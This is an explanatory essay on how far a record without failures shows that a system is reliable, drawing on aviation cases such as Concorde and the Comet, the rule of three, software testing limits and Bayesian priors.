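# When a record without failures is good evidence of reliability

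## What an uneventful record can and cannot show

Reliability is the ability of a machine, component or piece of software to keep working without failing. Engineers estimate it from tests, calculations and knowledge of materials, but most people are persuaded by years of use without disaster. Passengers reason this way about airliners, and regulators and insurers sometimes do too. People now apply the same reasoning to driverless cars and general-purpose AI models, which have much shorter histories.

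A clean record supports a claim of reliability only to the extent that an unreliable system would probably have failed visibly by now. Fifty years of carrying heavy lorries every day is good evidence that a bridge is strong, because a weak one would very likely have failed. But if a sprinkler system has spent fifty years in a building that never had a fire, its owner knows little more about how it would perform in one than on the day it was installed.

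Part of the difficulty is that engineers cannot measure reliability directly, as they can mass or volume, a contrast the sociologist John Downer (2017) draws in *The Aviation Paradox*. Reliability is a "negative" property because it consists in the absence of failure. It also depends on the circumstances in which people expect the system to work and on what they count as a failure.

### Naming the failure

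A record can be called failure-free only once someone has specified which bad event counts as a failure, such as a fatal crash or an engine shutdown. Airlines have accidents, but many of the systems on their aircraft have never caused a catastrophe. In 2011 the computer scientist John Rushby wrote in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error, although lesser accidents and incidents had. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, ended that record by most readings, because flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. But the software did what its specification required, so a narrow enough definition of "software error" would keep the record clean.

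Rushby explains that American aviation regulations sort possible aircraft failures into five categories of severity, from "no effect" to "catastrophic", which covers conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A catastrophic condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. A type of aircraft can therefore have a long record of lesser failures without any catastrophic ones.

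Some events count as failures in one record and near misses in another. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes a panel coming out of a Boeing fuselage in flight. The cabin decompressed violently but nobody died, though someone probably would have if the seats beside the hole had been occupied. The event belongs in a count of structural failures, but in a count of fatal accidents it is only a near miss, meaning an event that could have become the failure but did not.

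The definition of failure can also gradually narrow, which makes the record look better. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, describes how this happened with the Shuttle's main engines. Turbine blades in the engines' fuel pumps were cracking. The US Federal Aviation Administration treats a cracked blade as a failure, and by that definition the engines were doing badly, because about two-thirds of the blade sets that ran beyond a certain time on test had cracks. NASA came to count only a completely fractured blade, and by that definition no engine had yet failed. Feynman accepted that the narrower definition could be sound if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights, but NASA did not know whether they did.

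After defining the failure, an assessor needs to measure exposure, which is the number of opportunities to fail that the system has had, counted in flights, hours, miles or requests. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. For the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, they prefer the probability of failure on demand, since the system acts only when something else has gone wrong. The sprinkler's exposure is likewise the number of fires, which can be zero even after fifty years.

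### A worked example

Suppose that a new type of aircraft enters service and an assessor is considering two hypotheses about its rate of fatal crashes: 1 per 10 million flights (the low rate) and 1 per 100,000 flights (the high rate). Before the first flight the assessor thinks them equally likely. This is the assessor's prior, which means what someone believes about the failure rate before counting the record. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a belief, takes a simple form when written as odds:

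P(low | clean) / P(high | clean) = [P(low) / P(high)] × [P(clean | low) / P(clean | high)]

Here P(clean | high) is the probability of a clean record if the high rate is the true one, and the other terms are defined the same way. In words, the odds after seeing the record equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the record is under one hypothesis as under the other.

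If each flight independently has a probability *p* of crashing, the probability of *n* flights in a row without a crash is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

| Clean flights | Chance of this record at the low rate | Chance at the high rate | Likelihood ratio | Resulting belief in the low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 50,000 | 99.5% | 60.7% | 1.6 | 62% |
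| 100,000 | 99.0% | 36.8% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 500,000 | 95.1% | 0.7% | 141 | 99% |

Ten thousand flights without a crash raise the assessor's confidence in the low crash rate only from 50% to 52%, because the more dangerous aircraft had a nine in ten chance of producing the same record. After 500,000 flights without a crash, the assessor can be about 99% confident in the low rate, because the more dangerous aircraft had less than a one in a hundred chance of producing that record.

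That 99% comes from comparing only two hypotheses. If the assessor adds a third, of 1 crash per 5 million flights, the same 500,000 clean flights barely separate it from 1 per 10 million, with a likelihood ratio of 1.05. A clean record can rule out high failure rates but does little to distinguish among low ones, so statisticians often report an upper bound, the highest failure rate that the record leaves credible at a stated level of confidence.

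Confidence after a clean record also depends on the prior. After 500,000 clean flights, a sceptic who initially gave the low rate a 1 in 100 chance will give it about 59%, while the even-handed assessor will give it 99%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that when a system must almost never fail, any record testers can practicably gather is too short to supply most of the confidence required. Most of it has to come from the prior, and a strong prior needs its own scientific foundation.

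One failure shifts the odds far more than one success. In the example, a crash divides the odds on the low rate by 100, because the high rate makes a crash on any given flight a hundred times as likely. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976 and had no serious accident until July 2000, when one crashed on take-off from Paris. The fleet was tiny, so those 24 years included few flights. Downer puts the total for Concorde's whole career at about 50,000. Starting from even odds, a clean record of that length could not have raised belief in the low rate above 62%, and the single crash cut it to below 2%.

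The Shuttle's record was much shorter still. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He also found that reviewers often accepted a known risk because earlier flights had survived it. Challenger broke up on the programme's twenty-fifth flight. A vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight gets through 24 flights about 79% of the time, so someone who had considered the two estimates equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after those successes.

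### When finding nothing is evidence

Inferring safety from a lack of accidents is a form of what philosophers call the argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is not so because nobody has shown that it is. Scientists often draw conclusions from negative results, although logic textbooks have treated this kind of argument as a fallacy since John Locke. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, the psychologists Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) compare the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. The ghost argument is hopeless, but the drug argument seems acceptable, at least if somebody has run proper trials.

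The philosopher Douglas Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) likewise treats the form as reasonable in some settings and fallacious in others. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn 2004) argues that the cases differ in degree, and that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. The strength of the argument about the drug depends partly on the prior probability that the drug is toxic and partly on the trial's sensitivity, which is the probability that the trial finds a toxic effect if the drug is toxic. If the drug is initially as likely to be toxic as not, and the trial never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing makes the drug about 91% likely to be safe when the sensitivity is 90%, but only about 53% likely when it is 10%.

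A run of flights is a trial in this sense. Its sensitivity is the chance that it includes at least one failure if the aircraft is the more dangerous one in the worked example. That chance is about 10% for 10,000 flights and more than 99% for 500,000.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is, strictly, false. If a sign is more probable when a thing is present than when it is absent, then looking for the sign and not finding it must lower the probability that the thing is present. For example, finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear came by. But the person must really have looked, and must take account of everything else they know. If a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, smooth snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it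 isn't evidence either way. Stephens adds that the proof establishes only that the probability should fall, not by how much. The size of the drop depends on the likelihood ratio, and when that is close to 1 the motto is a reasonable rule of thumb.

Brewer (2024) argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that geologists studying the deep past are right to treat missing traces as evidence of absence, even when they had little hope of finding any, because doing so gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That seems a fair defence of a working assumption in research, but it does not help a regulator who needs to know how probable a crash is before deciding whether to let an aircraft carry passengers.

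### Four conditions

The worked example assumed four conditions that may not hold for a real technology. Each must hold at least roughly, because a different part of the calculation depends on it.

Exposure must be large, and the opportunities to fail must be independent of one another. Large exposure makes P(clean | high), the chance that a dangerous system would have a clean record anyway, small. Independence lets the assessor calculate it by multiplying together each flight's chance of being clean. That calculation is invalid when there is a common cause, one condition or fault that can make many units fail together. Learmount, in *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics*, reports a case in which strong bursts of solar radiation turned out to threaten flight-control computers across the Airbus A320 fleet. The aircraft that exposed the problem diverted safely to Tampa, but most younger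 A320s needed a software patch and nearly a thousand of the oldest might need new units. Even a large number of flights made while the sun was quiet had done little to test for that weakness.

Assessors must also know how the thing fails, because that knowledge supports their prior. An assessor who can justify starting at 10 to 1 in favour of the low rate reaches 96% confidence in it after 100,000 clean flights, while one who starts at even odds reaches 73%. Engineers can often justify such a prior by building a structure to withstand far more stress than it will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini caution that this works only where there is an identifiable stress and behaviour changes smoothly as that stress increases, and that software normally meets neither condition.

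For a past record to support a claim about future use, the design and the operating conditions must stay the same. A hypothesis such as "one crash per 10 million flights" is about a particular aircraft doing a particular job. If the manufacturer redesigns the wing, the assessor's 99% applies only to the old design. The same product can also be reliable in one setting and not in another. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from site to site.

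Finally, a failure that happened must have been likely to enter the record, because "clean" in the formula means only that no failure was recorded. The probability that a failure is recorded if it occurs is the reporting sensitivity. If it is only one in ten, 500,000 flights with no recorded failure are no stronger evidence than 50,000 fully observed ones, and the assessor's 99% falls to 62%. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic organiser who, asked whether Smith is coming, answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. That answer is almost no evidence if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, it means that Smith is coming.

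## How much failure-free operation is needed

An assessor who has named the failure and counted the exposure can turn a clean record into an upper bound with one division. The chance of *n* independent trials in a row without a failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, shrinks as the failure probability *p* grows, and the assessor looks for the value of *p* at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

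*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Any failure probability above 3/*n* had less than a one in twenty chance of producing a record without failures, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound and the shortcut the rule of three. A hundred trials without failures give a bound of 3%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the assessor replaces the 3 with 4.6. Neither 95% nor 99% is the probability that the true rate lies below the bound, because calculating that probability also requires a prior.

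Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit the rule to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), whose article in the Journal of the American Medical Association was titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Drug companies now use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in medical writing back to 1975.

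Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the example of a contrast agent, a substance injected to make scans clearer. The old agent was known to cause a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the new agent's risk of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. The 167 patients are weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because the old agent would also have caused no serious reactions in 78% of groups that size.

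Winkler and colleagues object that people use the bound as if it were an estimate. A doctor who chose between the two agents by comparing 1.8% with 0.15% would reject the new one simply because few patients had tried it. In their other example, the cautious bound made an illness look less likely than it was. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of being ill depended on how often the test raised false alarms, and the rule of three puts that rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. For a disorder that affects 1 baby in 250,000, Bayes' rule then gives Casey about a 2% chance of being ill. Winkler and colleagues used medical experts' knowledge of the test as well as the 13,000 results to estimate the false-alarm rate at 1 in 14,000, which raises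 her chance to about 5%.

An upper bound on the failure rate is still the right tool for a regulator checking whether a record has ruled out an intolerable rate, but it is a poor basis for weighing one risk against another.

### The chance of another clean stretch

An operator may care less about the rate itself than about whether the system will get through its next thousand hours. Littlewood and Strigini derived a formula for this. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, so that the chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). They imagine an assessor who starts with no reason to favour any value of λ over another. After *t*₀ hours without failure, Bayes' rule turns that flat prior into a belief about λ with density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of survival over this belief gives

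P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = ∫ e^(−λ*t*) *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

where the integral runs over all values of λ from zero upwards. When *t* equals *t*₀ the answer is one half. An assessor with no other evidence who wants even odds of a billion clean hours must therefore have watched a billion already. A 95% chance takes 19 billion. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of a further million is about 0.1%.

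The formula is consistent with the rule of three. Under this prior, the probability that λ lies below 3/*t*₀ is 95%, which is how people tend to interpret the bound even without assuming this prior.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is unrealistic, and an assessor who can justify a stronger prior will need a shorter record. But in one of their examples, the assessor wants a test of only 1,000 hours without failure to show that the system has a 50% chance of running another million hours without failure. For that, the assessor must have put the chance of surviving a million hours at 46% before the test began.

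### What testing can reach

The best-known target for ultra-high reliability comes from civil aviation, where a system should produce less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, or roughly 100 million hours in total, a system that exactly meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. They consider the target reasonable because each aircraft has many such systems. If the failure rate were ten times higher, that system alone would be expected to cause one catastrophe over the life of the fleet.

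By the rule of three, an assessor needs 3 billion failure-free hours to show at 95% confidence that a system meets the target. A single copy running continuously would take about 340,000 years to accumulate them.

Running many copies side by side helps, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. In the kind of test they considered, testers learn nothing until at least one copy fails. They calculated that the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford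 more than ten.

Repairing faults as testers find them would still not make the required testing practical, judging by Butler and Finelli's projections from published data on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

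Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Testers had to run the system for 22 times as long as its estimated mean time to failure to bring that estimate to 289 units of running time, and for 70 times as long to bring it to 1,054 units. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

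Testing can be sped up for systems that sit idle between inputs, because the evidence depends on how many inputs the program has handled, not on how long it has run. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for a program that receives one input a month. A flight-control computer already receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to remove, and testing it would still take over a million years.

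Computers have become much faster since then, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate very large amounts of operation cheaply. But they keep their basic conclusion, because a bigger simulation still leaves doubt about whether the simulator is sound and whether the program that checks each output can recognise a wrong one. They also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that nobody can ever show a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Thirty thousand demands without a failure support a claim of 1 in 10,000. For the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor, they report a requirement of 1 in a billion, which would take 3 billion demands without a failure.

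### What a fleet adds

Service experience, meaning exposure gathered in real use, accumulates much faster than testing because customers pay for it. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's large commercial jets, excluding those built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China, flew 78.3 million hours in 2025 and have flown 1.97 billion since 1959. The table gives the upper bound each amount of exposure would support if a particular failure had never occurred during it.

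| Exposure without the failure | Hours | 95% upper bound, failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies on continuous test for a year | 88,000 | 34,000 |
| All large commercial jets in 2025 | 78 million | 38 |
| 1,000 aircraft of one type over 30 years | 100 million | 30 |
| All large commercial jets since 1959 | 1.97 billion | 1.5 |

The bound for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft is more than a thousand times lower than the bound for the ten copies on test, but it is still thirty times the target. Even if a failure had never happened in the whole jet age, the bound would be slightly above the target, and at the 2025 rate of flying the industry would need another 13 years to reach 3 billion hours. That last row is also optimistic, because it treats all jets since 1959 as copies of one machine. A clean record can show that an airliner system is very reliable, but a claim of one failure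 in a billion hours for a new type must rest on something besides that type's own record. The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of hours.

### Concorde's clean record

Concordes had flown for 24 years without a fatal accident when, on 25 July 2000, one caught fire and crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. The AirSafe Journal's *Perception of Risk in the Wake of the Concorde Accident* (2000) cites a Washington Post article that described the crash as the end of the most remarkable safety record in aviation.

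Sources disagree about how many flights Concorde's record contained. Downer's total of 50,000 looks too low, and his figure of 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period looks far too high. The AirSafe Journal cites a former head of accident investigation at Boeing, who put Concorde's total at just under 80,000, and it gives the 737 over 80 million. AirDisaster.com's *Statistics* gives 80,000 for Concorde and 76 million for the 737. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2002) lists one Concorde destroyed and a rate of 12.02 losses per million departures, which implies about 83,000 departures.

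These numbers can be roughly checked. The aircraft that crashed had made 4,873 flights, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC, Tuesday 25 July 2000*. If all 14 Concordes in service had flown as often, the total would be about 68,000. Boeing counted 396 million departures by all large commercial jets up to the end of 2001, so Downer's figure for the 737 would mean that one model made well over half of them. A total of 80,000 for Concorde seems the best estimate. With that total, the even-handed assessor's confidence in the low crash rate in the earlier worked example would have risen to 69% instead of 62%.

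Before the crash, Concorde had made 80,000 flights without one, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of 37.5 crashes per million flights, or about 1 in 27,000. Boeing's figures to the end of 2001 show that jets of all types had been destroyed in accidents at an average rate of 1.72 per million departures, and the 737-300, -400 and -500 at a rate of 0.36. Concorde's record was therefore compatible with a loss rate 22 times the average for jets and about 100 times that of a common airliner. An aircraft with ten times the average loss rate would have had a one in four chance of completing the same 80,000 flights without a loss.

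According to the AirSafe Journal, the world's 737s made more flights every ten days than Concorde had made in its entire history, yet a month without a crash would not make the 737's record remarkable.

After the crash, Concorde's rate was about 12 per million flights, seven times the average for jets and 33 times the rate of those 737s. Downer may be right to conclude that it was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners, but one crash is weak evidence for the size of the gap. The 95% confidence interval around a single event in 83,000 flights runs from about 0.3 to 67 per million. A fleet with the average loss rate for jets would have had a 13% chance of losing at least one aircraft in that many flights. The AirSafe Journal leaves open whether the calculated rate is a fair measure of Concorde's underlying risk.

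Concorde had many more lesser failures on record. Tyrepress's *Concorde "Had History Of Tyre Failures"* reports that investigators counted 57 burst tyres since 1976, about one per 1,400 flights, and that six of the bursts damaged fuel tanks. The worst of these near misses happened at Washington in June 1979. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, says nobody had foreseen the failure in Paris, where a burst tyre set off a shock inside a tank that broke it open from within.

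The BEA's *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse* reports that the tyre ran over a strip of metal from another aircraft's engine cowling, and that a piece of tyre weighing about 4.5 kg then most probably struck the underside of the wing. The tank above was practically full, so the fuel had nowhere to go and pushed a panel outwards near the point of impact. The BEA's engineers could not reproduce the rupture with the test equipment they had, but their experiments confirmed that fuel can push a tank wall outwards in this way.

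Most of the 80,000 flights therefore gave no information about this danger, because no tyre burst on them. Even a complete and accurate record of 57 bursts without a crash would give an upper bound of 3/57, or one crash in every 19 bursts. In its recommendations, the BEA called Concorde's in-service experience "particularly limited" and noted that some of its systems malfunctioned more often than those of other aircraft. The BEA asked the authorities, manufacturers and airlines to put more effort into analysing the incidents that did occur.

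### When flights do not count separately

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one trial does not help predict the outcome of another. Whether this holds depends on the kind of failure. In a thousand aircraft of the same type, each set of bearings wears in its own way, so every aircraft is a separate sample of wear. But all thousand have the same design, so a design mistake is present in all of them. More copies test the design further only if they meet conditions that the others have not.

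Survey statisticians have a correction for samples that come in clusters, such as pupils drawn from the same few schools. If *n* observations fall into clusters of *m* observations each, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out alike. Suppose that an airline makes 100,000 clean flights in 1,000 clusters of 100, where the flights in each cluster share the same weather, route and maintenance work, and that ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 100,000 flights are worth about 9,200. The upper bound rises from 30 failures per million flights to about 330.

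More flying under the same conditions adds little evidence. If the airline makes ten times as many flights in the same 1,000 clusters, the million flights count as only about 9,900 independent ones. Further flights in those clusters can never raise the total above 10,000, which is the number of clusters divided by ρ. The formula is only a rough guide here, because statisticians derived it for the precision of an average, not for records without failures, and nobody knows the true ρ for a fleet of aircraft. But it shows why flying in more varied conditions can add more evidence than making more flights in the same ones.

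Dependence also undermines the usual way of claiming more reliability than a test can show. Engineers build systems with spare parts that can take over from one another, then multiply the parts' probabilities of failure. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, multiplying gives a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail. Downer points out that this is valid only if the parts fail for unrelated reasons. Birds fly in flocks, for instance, so an aircraft that has just taken a bird into one engine is more likely than usual to take one into the other.

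The software equivalent of a spare part is a second or third program that different programmers have written to the same specification, with a vote to settle disagreements. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that one reason is that some inputs are harder than others. An input that makes one team's program fail is probably a hard one, so it is more likely to make another team's program fail too.

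Versions of a program may fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and a long test can miss this. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two of them would fail at the same moment only about three times in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, there would still be about a 92% chance of observing none in a 100-year test. Testers who took this result as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

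In the most extreme case, no amount of ordinary operation is good evidence of reliability. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on their Boeing 787s at regular intervals. Laboratory testing had shown that a software counter in each generator control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, causing the unit to shut down its generator. A counter that advances a hundred times a second takes that long to reach 2³¹. Each 787 has four main units, and if a crew had powered them all up together, all four would shut down their generators at the same time, cutting off the aircraft's alternating current even in flight. Having four units protected the aircraft against a worn part in any one of them, but not against an error in the software they all ran.

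If 1,000 of these aircraft were each switched off once a month, the fleet could build up almost 9 million powered hours in a year without the fault appearing. The rule of three would then put the rate of such power losses below about one in 3 million hours. Yet any aircraft left on for 248 days would be certain to fail. The relevant exposure is the number of 248-day stretches of continuous power, and the fleet would have had none.

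## How knowledge of failure causes makes a shorter record count

Laboratory testers found the 787's counter fault, which could have stayed hidden through millions of hours in service. Engineers can often find the weaknesses of physical parts in advance too. Failure physics is tested knowledge of how things break, such as through metal fatigue, and an assessor who has it can draw stronger conclusions from a short record.

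### Metal fatigue

A load far too small to break a metal part in one pull can break it if applied and removed thousands of times. Each cycle of stress lengthens a tiny crack, which usually starts where stress concentrates, such as at a rivet hole or sharp corner. An airliner's cabin goes through one large cycle per flight, because its skin stretches as the plane climbs into thinner air and relaxes as it descends.

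Engineers can measure how fast a crack grows. For much of a crack's life, the growth per cycle follows a rule named after the engineer Paul Paris:

d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)ᵐ

Here *a* is the length of the crack, *N* is the number of cycles, and *C* and *m* are constants that engineers measure for each alloy. Δ*K* describes how severely each cycle loads the metal at the crack's tip, and is proportional to the stress multiplied by √*a*. In many metals *m* is between 2 and 4. If it is 4, the number of cycles that a crack takes to grow from length *a*₁ to length *a*₂ is proportional to

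(1/*a*₁ − 1/*a*₂) / stress⁴

Halving the stress on a part makes a crack take 16 times as long to grow, so a modest safety margin greatly extends the part's life. For the same reason, one laboratory cycle at double the service stress can count for 16 cycles in service, provided that the part still breaks in the same way.

Engineers use the same relationship to decide how often to inspect. Suppose a panel breaks when a crack reaches 50 mm, and inspectors can reliably find cracks of 10 mm. If a crack takes 3,000 flights to grow from 10 mm to 50 mm, an inspection every 1,500 flights gives them two chances to find it. An instrument that finds cracks of 2 mm would give them six times as long, because cracks grow slowly while they are short.

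Some designs do not rely on inspectors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) slides *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011) describe two such approaches: keeping the stress so low that no crack forms, or retiring the structure before its fatigue life runs out.

Engineers can conclude much more from a short test if they understand fatigue. If one cabin survives 50,000 cycles on a test rig, the rule of three alone gives an upper bound of about one failure in 17,000 cycles. But an engineer who knows how widely fatigue lives vary between specimens can divide the 50,000 by a safety factor, say 5. Every cabin of that design can then make 10,000 flights with little risk of fatigue failure, which adds up to 5 million flights for a fleet of 500 aircraft.

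### The De Havilland Comet

In 1952 the Comet, built by the British company De Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. In De Havilland's fatigue test, a section of the cabin lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles, many times the number any Comet had flown. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights. Comets returned to service on 23 March, and on 8 April another broke up after only 900 such flights. The two crashes killed 56 people.

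Investigators put a third Comet in a tank of water and pressurised its cabin repeatedly. It burst after about 3,000 cycles, including the flights it had already made. Past experience suggested that the longest fatigue life could be nine times the shortest, so they expected Comet cabins to fail after between 1,000 and 9,000 cycles. Applying the same reasoning to De Havilland's 18,000 cycles would have given a range of 6,000 to 54,000. Ordinary variation therefore could not explain why De Havilland's test had overestimated the cabin's life by so much.

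The explanation was that De Havilland, following British regulations, had also loaded its test section to twice the normal cabin pressure. That overload permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched zones, which slowed the growth of cracks in later cycles. No Comet in service had been through such an overload, so the test section was more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service.

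The Comet's earlier flights could not have exposed this mistake in time. The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but fatigue failures become more likely with age. A safe flight by a Comet that had made 200 flights did not test whether a Comet would still be safe after 1,200.

British researchers later put another Comet's fuselage through 11,319 cycles. Cracks appeared at the corners of nine windows and two escape hatches, and the researchers watched them through a periscope and repaired them when they were about to spread catastrophically. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* reports that, a year after the accident reports came out, British rules began to require fatigue tests on a complete pressure cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

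### Why software lacks these margins

A mechanical engineer can partly control a part's reliability through its design, for instance by making the part thicker. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a software designer has very little such control. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and it often performs radically new functions, so designers can learn little from earlier successes.

They emphasize software's lack of continuity most. A beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine, but a program that handles the inputs 9 and 11 correctly may still fail on 10. Software failures come from specific and non-obvious combinations of events. The 787's counter worked perfectly on its 247th day, and an inspector would have found no warning sign comparable to a growing crack. Software also has no equivalent of accelerated testing, because nobody knows how to measure how much "stress"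 an environment puts on a program.

Littlewood and Strigini add that building the same functions in hardware usually would not help. If the hardware has to be as complex as the program it replaces, it can contain design faults that are just as hard to find.

Good programming practice still provides some evidence. Careful checking is meant to remove faults, so Littlewood and Strigini treat it in their 2011 article as evidence that a program may contain no faults. They do not think it shows that the program fails at a particular low rate, such as once in 10,000 demands.

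### Starting from the most pessimistic prior

An assessor who knows what causes failures can justify part of a prior, but rarely a complete one. An engineer might be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in 100 million" without being able to say how likely every other rate is. A standard Bayesian calculation needs all those probabilities. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that people often fill the gaps with a mathematically convenient curve. They add that the conclusion depends heavily on these invented details when a record contains few or no failures.

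They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, a method that takes the most pessimistic prior consistent with what the assessor can justify. Suppose that an assessor can justify only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after *n* clean trials, that the rate is below a less demanding bound *p*. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates:

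- It puts θ on ε itself. This is the highest rate that meets the target, so it makes a clean record as unlikely as possible for a system that meets it.
- It puts the remaining 1 − θ on a rate at the bound *p*, or a hair above it. The claim is then false by the smallest possible amount, so an unacceptable system has the best possible chance of producing the clean record.

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor's statement allows:

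confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Solving for the number of clean trials needed to reach confidence *c* gives

*n* ≈ ln[*c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ)] / (*p* − ε)

For example, an assessor may want to be 99% sure that the rate is below one in a million, with a target of one in 100 million. If θ is 90%, the logarithm is ln 11, or about 2.4, and *p* − ε is 0.99 in a million, so the assessor needs about 2.4 million clean trials.

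| Prior confidence that the target is met | Clean trials needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 million |
| 50% | 4.6 million |
| 90% | 2.4 million |
| 95% | 1.7 million |

Raising the prior confidence from 50% to 90% nearly halves the testing needed, but only if the assessor can justify the 90%. An assessor who claims 90% when the evidence supports only 50% will stop after 2.4 million trials, believing the confidence is 99% when it is 92%.

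The method can also require more testing than the rule of three does. It never supports a claim better than the target, and claims close to the target take many trials. With 90% prior confidence, showing a rate below 1.5 in 100 million takes about 480 million trials without a failure, whereas the standard 99% upper bound needs 307 million.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than those drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

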